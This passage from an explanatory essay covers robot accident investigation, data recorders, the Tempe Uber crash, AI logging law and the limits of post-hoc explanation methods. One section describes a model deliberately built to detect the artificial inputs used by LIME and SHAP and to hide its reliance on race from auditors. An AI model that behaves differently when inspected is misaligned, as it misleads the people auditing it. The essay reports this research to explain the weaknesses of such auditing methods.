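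The work had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. According to ISO's published abstract, the standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so robots in homes and hospitals fall outside it. It is meant to deal with all significant hazards of these machines in intended use and foreseeable misuse, but the abstract includes no duty to explain a robot's decisions or make them traceable. The detailed text could still contain such a requirement, or the committee could add one before publication. The committee has decent grounds for starting with falls, since engineers can test how often a robot loses its balance without knowing why its controller moved a foot. A manufacturer can go further by assessing its humanoid under IEEE 7001, which applies to any autonomous system, but this is voluntary for now.

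## What recorded data can show after a robot accident

Most of IEEE 7001's requirements for accident investigators concern recorded data. After an accident, the robot may be broken and the witnesses may be hurt, mistaken or anxious to avoid blame, so a record made at the time is often the best evidence. Traceability means being able to reconstruct from such records what a system sensed, decided and did. It differs from explanation, though the two are easily confused, because a good log lets investigators work out what happened and in what order, but only sometimes why.

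Suppose the robot with two obstacle sensors runs the counting network. It stops suddenly in a corridor, and a nurse walks into it. The log contains two sensor readings of 0.5, a network output of 1 and a command to stop. An investigator can tell from this that the sensors agreed, so the disagreement alarm was false, and that the mistake arose between the readings and the output. The log doesn't show the cause, which is that the network counts the sensors instead of comparing them. The investigator would have to examine the network itself to discover that.

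### The ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones record more than 1,000 quantities. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots should carry an equivalent that continuously records sensor data and the robot's relevant internal states. They considered it critical for discovering how and why a robot caused an accident, and doubted that robots would win public trust without it. (The name is a little confusing. In aviation a black box is a recorder, while in AI the phrase usually means a system whose workings nobody can see.)

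Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, listed what a data recorder should store for Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors. The list includes sampled camera images and sound, the commands sent to the motors, the actual positions of the joints, and the robot's speech, battery level, internet connection and location. The recorder should also store the AI's high-level decisions. Because storage is limited, new records overwrite the oldest. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, but one in a car may hold as little as 30 seconds.

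Investigators would combine this data with interviews and physical evidence to establish what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it from happening again. To establish why, Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, which links events into a graph of causes. Each link has to pass a counterfactual test, which requires that the later event would not have happened without the earlier one.

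In an invented case used to illustrate the method, an elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen and her care robot fails to call for help. The robot's log doesn't record the fall, but it does record the robot repeatedly asking aloud for help with its connection to the home's central hub. Rose presumably didn't understand these requests. The robot needed that connection to receive data from the fall sensors around the flat. The investigators therefore recommend adding a backup connection and having the robot report such faults to an engineer instead of to Rose. The case is fictional, so it can't prove that the method works, but it illustrates how a robot's failure may have little to do with its AI.

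Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft open standard, free for anyone to read and use. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. In one sample record, from a small wheeled robot, six of the eight infrared sensors read 0.05 and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. The record also contains a code for turning left and the reason "obstacle detected", which an investigator can compare with the sensor readings.

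The draft standard for an Ethical Black Box, a data recorder for robots, makes the field for decisions and reasons optional, along with the fields for sensors and motors. It does require the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot, which helps to establish accountability whatever kind of AI the robot uses. By default, the recorder would store movements and short-range sensor readings once every two seconds, and camera images perhaps once every ten. That may be enough for a slow robot in a living room, but a car at 45 miles per hour travels 40 metres in two seconds. In Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), Winfield acknowledged that the draft was incomplete and covered only the data and its format.

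### From logging decisions to logging reasons

The IEEE 7001 scale for accident investigators starts with a simple recording and becomes more demanding at higher levels. Winfield and colleagues gave a shortened version for robots in their 2021 paper on the draft standard. The levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets the first three.

| Level | What the robot or its makers must provide |
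|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, plus the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

For deep learning, the largest step is from level 3 to level 4. A level-3 log might record the decision to brake, and a level-4 log would add the reason, such as a pedestrian ahead. According to Winfield and colleagues, recording reasons requires access to the control system's internal processes, which a robot's programming interface wouldn't normally provide.

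Hand-written software can be made to record why a robot acted. If a programmer has written a rule that the robot turns left whenever its right-hand sensor reads above 0.1, she can add a line that records the condition each time it is met. The recorded reason is the real one because the same condition triggers both the turn and the log entry. A deep network may have no such rule to record.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that a robot's recorder store the internal states of its "ethical governor", a component that reasons about ethics, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why" the robot decided wrongly. This is plausible if people wrote the governor's rules and know what each state means, but not if the governor is a deep network.

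### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to intervene in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

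Uber's software worked in stages. The perception stage combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The prediction stage relied on what such objects usually do and on the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The car recorded the results of each stage, so the investigators could put them in order.

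| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | – |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | – |
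| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

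Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions, but calculating a speed takes at least two positions. Suppose a person was 5 metres from the car's lane a second ago and is 3.6 metres from it now. She is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and would reach the lane in about two and a half seconds. Without the earlier position, the software has only her current distance. It therefore treated Herzberg as stationary or, when a classification lasted a little longer, predicted that she would travel along the next lane as a car or bicycle would.

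The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB explained that the software's design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, though it could sometimes predict such a crossing if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of collision. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop. The car didn't brake hard at all. Uber worried about violent manoeuvres after false alarms, so it had programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, in which the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber also had not designed the software to brake as hard as possible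 merely to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Investigators could find these causes without looking inside the classifier, which was probably a deep network. People had written the rules about tracking history and delayed braking, and the log recorded when those rules took effect. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to use the maximum permitted braking even when that could only reduce the force of a collision. The timeline doesn't show why the classifier alternated between vehicle, bicycle and "other", but Uber didn't need to know that to make either change.

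The NTSB's main conclusion depended even less on understanding the AI. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for about a third of the time that the car was moving on public roads, including most of the last six seconds. Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and in 17 of them its system avoided the collision. (The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.)

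Most of this evidence came from Uber. The investigators compared Uber's data on the car's movements with data from Volvo's separate recorders and found that they matched, but Volvo's equipment had no record of how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. Uber also told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). This is weak evidence that the new version was safe, because Uber's engineers had already studied this crash when they changed the software, and the new version might still have failed with a different unusual pedestrian.

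### The same crash with an end-to-end policy

If a single end-to-end network had driven the car, its log could have contained the same camera images, radar and lidar data, speeds and commands, along with the same video of the operator. Investigators could still have established that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and that the operator was looking down, and they could have reached the same conclusion about the probable cause.

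But the entries for "bicycle", "stationary" and the rest would be missing, because no stage of the software would have produced them. Investigators would know that the network had received data about a person on the road and hadn't braked in time, without knowing whether it had failed to detect her or had predicted her path wrongly. They would have no rule about tracking history to find and repair. (The network might have driven better than Uber's software, of course; a less informative log doesn't make a worse driver.)

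Some designers train a driving network to output a list of objects along with the car's movements. The recorder could store that list, but investigators would have to check whether the braking depended on it, because a network can list a pedestrian and still make little use of that information when computing how to brake.

Investigators could also experiment with the network after the crash if the maker had kept the exact version that was driving. They could rerun it on the recorded data and change one thing at a time, for example by removing the bicycle from the images. If the network then braked in time, the bicycle had made a difference. Why-because analysis uses a similar counterfactual test. Such experiments require a far more detailed recording than one compressed image every ten seconds, and the edited images might differ from real ones in other ways that affect the network.

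Even a successful experiment may not lead to a simple repair. Uber's engineers could change how their software treated tracking history and leave the rest alone. The makers of an end-to-end policy would probably have to add examples of people pushing bicycles and retrain the network, which could change its behaviour in unrelated situations. They would then need to test it again much more widely.

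Software agents, which use language models to carry out tasks on computers, can leave records that are easier to read. In August 2026, researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research used agents' recorded messages and reasoning to infer the motives behind an incident at OpenAI, the subject of beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Other outsiders seldom have such material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, because companies contribute voluntarily and may consider that text sensitive. The chain of thought's value as evidence also depends on whether it matches what produced the behaviour.

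### A staged accident with an exoskeleton

Investigators of a real accident rarely find out whether their conclusions were right, so in February 2024 Winfield and his colleagues staged an accident whose cause the organisers knew but the investigators did not. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise. Volunteers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played warehouse workers, managers and a paramedic. One volunteer, in the role of Paul, wore a powered exoskeleton that helps the wearer lift heavy loads.

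In the story, Paul argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul goes back to work alone against his manager's advice. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. Paul later says the exoskeleton stopped responding, while his manager suspects he was too upset to control it properly. The organisers had planned for the exoskeleton to lose power, and they disconnected it while Paul wasn't moving a box.

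An ethical black box for an exoskeleton recorded 12 values once a second. Some measured electrical activity in the wearer's muscles, and others were the positions, torques and temperatures of the exoskeleton's elbows. A fault on the day of the accident kept the box from recording any muscle data. Two investigators, who had not seen the accident or been told about it, interviewed everyone involved and then examined the log.

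They quickly decided that there had been two accidents. In the first, the log recorded no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the argument, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but they couldn't be confident without the muscle data. In the second, every recorded value dropped to zero when Paul fell, and they correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. The log thus supported Paul's account over his manager's theory about his emotional state, a disagreement that interviews alone might not have settled.

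Winfield and colleagues called the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but in the discussion afterwards the team recognised that a recorder fault could also produce them. They recommended adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry that shows the robot is switched on and working. Other evidence pointed to a power failure, since Paul said he couldn't move his arms to protect his face and the paramedic found the exoskeleton stiff. The investigators had trouble interpreting the data and wanted a tool to plot or replay it, which level 5 of IEEE 7001 requires. They wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

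This was a single exercise run by people who had developed the recorder, and no second team investigated the same accident without the log. It therefore can't show how much the recorder improves investigations in general. The cause was also simple. A power failure explains why the exoskeleton stopped, whereas the Tempe classifier put Herzberg in the wrong category with no reported sensor or system failure.

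### What the law requires machines to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which a system may become dangerous, and allow its provider and deployer to monitor it in use. Companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article specifies which events to record only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't require systems to record the reasons for their decisions.

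The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty and Article 13 to the same dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Like Article 13, the duty should apply through the machinery rules to robots that count as machinery.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, also requires logging for machines that operate with some autonomy and have "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Makers must enable these machines to record data on their safety-related decision-making, and the data must remain available for a year. This seems close to level 4 of IEEE 7001, but a maker could plausibly argue that recording inputs, decisions and movements is enough. It is also unclear whether a network counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after training. The regulation reserves the records only for showing a national authority that the machine complies, so this provision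 gives an injured worker no right to see them.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, requires cars that can keep their lane without constant driver supervision to have a data storage system for automated driving. The system records when the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Some entries include a coded reason, such as the driver braking or the system failing. In Tempe, such a record would have established that the software was driving until the operator took the wheel, which matters when a court decides who was responsible. It would not have shown that the software at times classified the pedestrian as a bicycle or that it discarded her earlier positions. The UN's vehicle regulators have since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving that has its own data storage requirements.

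Robots in people's homes may leave useful records that no independent investigator has the authority or skill to examine. In 2020 Winfield, Winkle and colleagues wrote that social robots had no equivalent of the agencies that investigate air accidents, and doubted that Britain's care and workplace regulators had the expertise to investigate. A family like Rose's would have depended on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong.

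## Whether after-the-fact explanations match what the network did

Engineers can tell from an end-to-end robot's log that it braked on an empty pavement, but not why. They can try to work out the reason afterwards by applying a separate method to the trained network that estimates what the decision depended on. This estimate is called a post-hoc explanation. These methods matter for premise 2 because, if they work, we can find out why a deep network made a decision even though nobody can read its weights.

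### What a why-question asks

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. "Why did the robot brake?" may mean "why did it brake rather than drive on?", and then a shadow on the pavement is a good answer. It may also mean "why did it brake rather than steer?" The shadow doesn't explain that, because it was equally a reason to steer. A better answer might be that a wall left no room to steer. Philosophers call the set of alternatives a contrast class. Schuster and Boge argue that the best kind of explanation depends on what the person asking needs.

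Explanation methods account for a decision by comparing the input with something else, though users may never notice the comparison. Some methods use slightly altered versions of the input, while others use a baseline, such as a black image or the average customer. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her but accepted her neighbour may therefore get a correct explanation of why her score was below average, which doesn't answer her question.

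Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are feature attributions, which score each input by its contribution to the output. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have led to a different decision.

### Saliency maps and LIME

A saliency map shows which pixels mattered to an image classifier, usually as a heat map on top of the picture. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

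Here x is the image and S is the network's score for a class such as "pedestrian". For each pixel, the method computes how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and colours the pixel accordingly. Training also uses slopes, but with respect to the weights rather than the pixels.

Gradients can distinguish the two-sensor networks, which no test with on-off readings could tell apart. If ageing sensors read 0.9 and 0.3, the counting network outputs 1.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. Raising either reading would lower that output, so the gradient is −1 for both sensors. The comparing network outputs 0.6, with a gradient of +1 for the first sensor and −1 for the second. But many saliency maps show only the size of each gradient, not its sign, and such maps are identical for the two networks.

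Gradients also mislead where a score has levelled off. Imagine a braking score that rises with a sensor's reading until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. At a reading of 3 the gradient is zero, although the robot is braking only because of that sensor. A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by moving the input gradually from a baseline x̄ to its actual value and adding up the gradients on the way:

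E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from a baseline of 0, and 0 after that. The sensor therefore gets 3 × 1/3 = 1, the whole score.

Other variants are meant to give clearer pictures. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer and produces coarse but readable patches. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network.

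LIME needs no access to the inside of a network. To explain one refused loan, it makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on all of them, and fits a simple formula that imitates the network's answers, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as a search for the formula g that minimises

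Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the network, x′ runs over the altered copies, π(x′) measures how close each copy is to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas.

Someone has to choose how near a situation must be to count as close, and LIME's explanation can depend on that choice. In a small neighbourhood of the readings 0.9 and 0.3, LIME would give the counting network's sensors coefficients of −1 each, the same as the gradient. If it instead gave equal weight to the four on-off situations, the best straight-line formula would have coefficients of zero for both sensors, even though the network's output depends only on them.

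### Dividing the credit for braking

SHAP borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint project among its participants. Imagine the inputs arriving one at a time, and credit each with the change in the output when it arrives. Since the order matters, average over all possible orders. For n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

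where S runs over all the groups of inputs that don't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the output when only that group is available. With twenty inputs there are more than a million groups, so SHAP usually estimates the values. Slack and colleagues point out that its general version fits a formula just as LIME does, but takes the weights from game theory. To "remove" an input, it substitutes values from other examples.

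The sum is short when a network has two inputs. For example, two networks, F and G, might each compute a braking score from a camera and a radar.

| Working sensors | Score of F | Score of G |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Radar only | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Camera only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In F, the radar adds 0.2 if it arrives first (from 0.1 to 0.3) and 0.4 if it arrives after the camera (from 0.5 to 0.9). Its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The camera adds 0.4 if it arrives first and 0.6 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In G, the radar adds 0.3 in either order and the camera adds 0.5 in either order. F and G therefore have identical explanations, with 0.3 for the radar and 0.5 for the camera.

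Suppose the robot brakes whenever the score reaches 0.35, and mud covers the camera. The robot brakes if it uses G, which gives a score of 0.4, but drives on if it uses F, which gives 0.3. An engineer who had only the two explanations could not predict this difference.

The reason is that F's sensors together add 0.2 more than the sum of what they add separately, and the Shapley rule splits that extra 0.2 equally between them. With the scores for no sensor and both sensors fixed, the radar's value is half of (0.8 + radar-only score − camera-only score), so it depends only on the difference between the two single-sensor scores. Any network that scores 0.2 higher with the camera alone than with the radar alone gets the same explanation, whether its radar-only score is 0 or 0.8.

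The Shapley values are still a reasonable way to divide up the credit for a score of 0.9, but they are not an answer to the question about mud on the camera.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation would answer it immediately: without the camera, F would have scored 0.3 and not braked. For a loan, the equivalent is the statement that the applicant would have succeeded without one late payment. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in 2017 as a way to inform people about automated decisions without opening the black box. A program searches for the altered input x′ that minimises

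λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the outcome the person wanted, d(x, x′) is the distance between the altered input and the real one, and λ determines how much it matters to hit the outcome exactly. The search thus looks for a small change that is enough to reverse the decision.

The resulting statement is true of the network, but a refusal generally has many counterfactuals. The same applicant might also have succeeded with 3,000 euros more income or at a different address, so a lender could report the late payment and leave out the address. A counterfactual also does not reveal how the network works, as the example of the two-sensor networks showed.

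### What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation can seem plausible without being faithful to what the network did. A heat map that highlights the dog in a photograph looks sensible to people, but the network may have relied on the grass.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's behaviour for a particular input. A stricter definition would require the explanation to describe the model's computation. Most tests measure faithfulness only in the first sense, since they work by changing the input and recording the output.

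One such measure, infidelity, changes the input by some amount I, uses the attributions φ to predict the change in the score s, and averages the squared error over many changes:

E[(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Two other measures use the few inputs that an explanation marks as important. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the score when the network gets only those inputs, so a small drop counts in the explanation's favour. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the network gets every input except those, so a large drop is better.

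Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a robot's camera and radar are backups for each other, so that either one or both together contribute 0.8 to the braking score, and a lidar contributes another 0.1. One explanation names the camera and another names the lidar. The camera explanation scores better on sufficiency, because the camera alone keeps the score at 0.8 out of the full 0.9, while the lidar alone keeps it at only 0.1. The lidar explanation scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing the lidar lowers the score by 0.1, while removing the camera doesn't lower it at all, since the radar takes over.

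Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which changes to the input should count, and that this must depend on the purpose of the explanation. In the United States, for example, lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and that requirement supports some measures over others. This seems right, and it means that a company that calls its explanations faithful has said very little until it names the measure.

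### The missing answer key

Explanations of a deep network's decisions are hard to test, partly because researchers don't know the true reasons for those decisions. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers can check a dog classifier's outputs against labelled photographs, but they have no similar record of why the network produced those outputs, and they wouldn't need an explanation method if they had one.

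Human experts' judgements can serve as a substitute for direct evidence of what the network did. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. Two radiologists set the standard by outlining ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group outlined them again for comparison. Only X-rays that the network had diagnosed correctly were counted. The best combination, Grad-CAM with one particular network, overlapped with the standard 26.6% less well than the second group did. It did 29.4% worse on a more lenient measure, which requires only that the hottest point of the map lie inside the outline. The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, yet the hottest point was on the device only 36% of the time. Results varied a lot, however, and for consolidation,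 in which fluid fills part of the lung, the map's overlap was 56% better than the radiologists'.

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the method is at fault. Perhaps the maps misrepresented the network, or perhaps they correctly showed that it had used some other part of the image. In the second case a faithful map would *deserve* a bad score. (Some researchers would avoid the problem with models that people can follow from the start, and *MedicalPatchNet*, a self-explaining network for chest X-rays, comes very close to a standard network in accuracy.)

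*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer in the data from those that influence the model. The radiologists' outlines show where the disease is, but a faithful explanation must show what influenced the model. The framework uses artificial data in which researchers can remove a feature cleanly and measure its true influence. They can then check explanations against that measurement, but a method that does well on artificial problems could still fail on X-rays.

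### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Some tests of an explanation don't require knowing the correct one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map explaining what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier, Inception v3, with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, and from a hybrid of it with Grad-CAM, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized.

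Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In its map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The randomisation scrambled the signs of the attributions almost at once, but someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed that.

The same researchers also shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 7 might have the label 2, and trained networks until they got more than 95% of these nonsense labels right. A network can do this only by memorising, and on new images these networks did no better than chance. Guided backpropagation nevertheless highlighted most of a handwritten 0, as if its shape had mattered. Such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any image without a trained network.

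*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises *Sanity Checks*, arguing that its results depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a map of almost any network will show that object. When the researchers used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. That is a fair defence of this one method, but passing means little, since a map can respond to changes in the weights and still describe the network badly.

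### Models built to deceive, and methods that disagree

A dishonest company could exploit LIME and SHAP because their altered copies are often unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with 25 years of work experience. Slack and colleagues showed that a model can treat such artificial cases differently from real ones. They started with a classifier that labelled defendants as high-risk purely by race, using data on 6,172 people from Florida, and modified it to ignore race whenever an input looked artificial. LIME then ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test data, and SHAP no longer ranked race first for 84% of them. Volkswagen used a similar trick when it programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

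An inspector who can read the program would find the switch, so the attack works mainly against outsiders who can only submit inputs. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defence. Honest developers face a milder version of the problem. If training never included impossible applicants, it did nothing to make the network's answers about them sensible, and an explanation based on those answers may be a poor guide to how the network treats real people. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts attributions as faithful only if they predict what happens when someone changes the input, and only if training prepared the model for that kind of change.

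A careful user might run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 said they almost always compared methods this way and 21 said they often found disagreements. One described a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

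Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its rank for less than 10% of the top eleven words. On photographs, the correlation between LIME and SHAP, which ranked large patches of the image, was 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank single pixels, was 0.001.

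Some of the study's better scores are less impressive than they look. One measure is the proportion of top features that two methods share, and for the criminal-justice data the researchers took the top five out of only seven. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so the lowest possible score is 60%.

Disagreement also doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they may be measuring different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to the input, while Integrated Gradients accounts for the whole change from a baseline. In practice, users don't know what to do when explanations conflict. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

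### Why agreement can still be wrong

Schuster and Boge think that consistency is generally the only check available while the answer key is missing, and they propose two criteria for it. *Explanatory robustness* requires different methods with the same goal to agree. If X(z) and X̂(z) are two methods' explanations of a decision z, then the distance between them, once they are in a comparable form, should be small:

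d(X(z), X̂(z)) < ε

The methods should also give different explanations for very different decisions. This rules out methods that agree only because they all return the same picture whatever the network does.

*Explanation method robustness* applies to each method separately, and Schuster and Boge want it established first. Similar decisions should get similar explanations, and different decisions should get different ones:

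if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

where d′ measures how different two decisions are. The same criterion applies to whole networks, and on that version guided backpropagation fails the 2018 test, because it gave a trained network and a random one almost the same map. Another failure they report concerns a constant shift in the input data. It left the network's predictions identical but caused several kinds of saliency map to give wrong attributions.

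Schuster and Boge require both criteria because several methods can agree and all be mistaken. They quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", but explanation methods are often not independent. LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial inputs, so both can be wrong about a model that behaves oddly on those inputs. Several saliency methods tend to trace edges, so they will agree on the outline of a bird whether or not the network used it.

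Developers can deliberately train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes. This training may also make the model simpler, which would make the explanations better. But agreement alone can't show that the model became simpler, because the developer trained for agreement.

The criteria are useful for rejecting explanations, but it is less clear how much more confidence an explanation deserves for passing them. The tolerances (ε, δ and so on) depend on the context, so a lenient assessor can accept almost any explanation. Schuster and Boge also acknowledge that their study is purely conceptual and that nobody has yet measured how strongly passing the criteria correlates with being correct.

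### Proofs that some questions have no answer here

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the F and G example for every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which users often take as a reason to trust these methods.

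An attribution can satisfy completeness and still mislead. Suppose a loan score rises from 40 for someone with no credit cards to 70 for someone with three, then falls to 55 for someone with five. If an applicant has five cards and the baseline is none, completeness requires the attribution for credit cards to be 55 − 40 = +15. She might easily conclude that another card would help, when it would lower her score further.

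An attribution of zero can also be misleading. Suppose both obstacle sensors read 1 and the baseline is 0. Switching the first sensor from 0 to 1 raises the counting network's output from 0 to 1, and switching the second brings it back to 0. Each sensor's Shapley value is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, even though turning off either sensor would set off the alarm.

The theorem concerns a user who has to decide between two hypotheses about a network from the attributions alone, for example whether more income would raise or lower the score. Her *sensitivity* and *specificity* are the rates at which she correctly recognises each kind of network, in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

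specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of using the explanation would give one half for each, which already reaches this limit. The proof shows that a network can be left unchanged near the applicant but altered far away, near the baseline, to give the attribution any value. This requires a network flexible enough for such alterations, as most useful ones are.

This result covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict what would happen if they raised or lowered a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. On simple tables of data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better, but on images no method did. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network many times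 to find out. For F and G, a single run with the camera switched off would be enough.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, describes a further limit on ranking correlated features, such as salary and spending, by importance. Two equally accurate networks may rely on them differently, one mostly on salary and the other mostly on spending. A ranking that is faithful to each network can therefore change when the bank retrains its model, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to rank the features as tied. A computer has checked the four-line proof. The instability matters if the bank wants to explain credit risk in general, but an applicant who asks about the model that refused her needs only the explanation for that model.

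*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values with the results of experiments on a language model. Researchers changed each of 116 features inside the model and measured the effects. The SHAP values had a modest correlation with the size of the effects, at 0.26 to 0.28, and a correlation close to zero with their direction. The weights of a simple linear model predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

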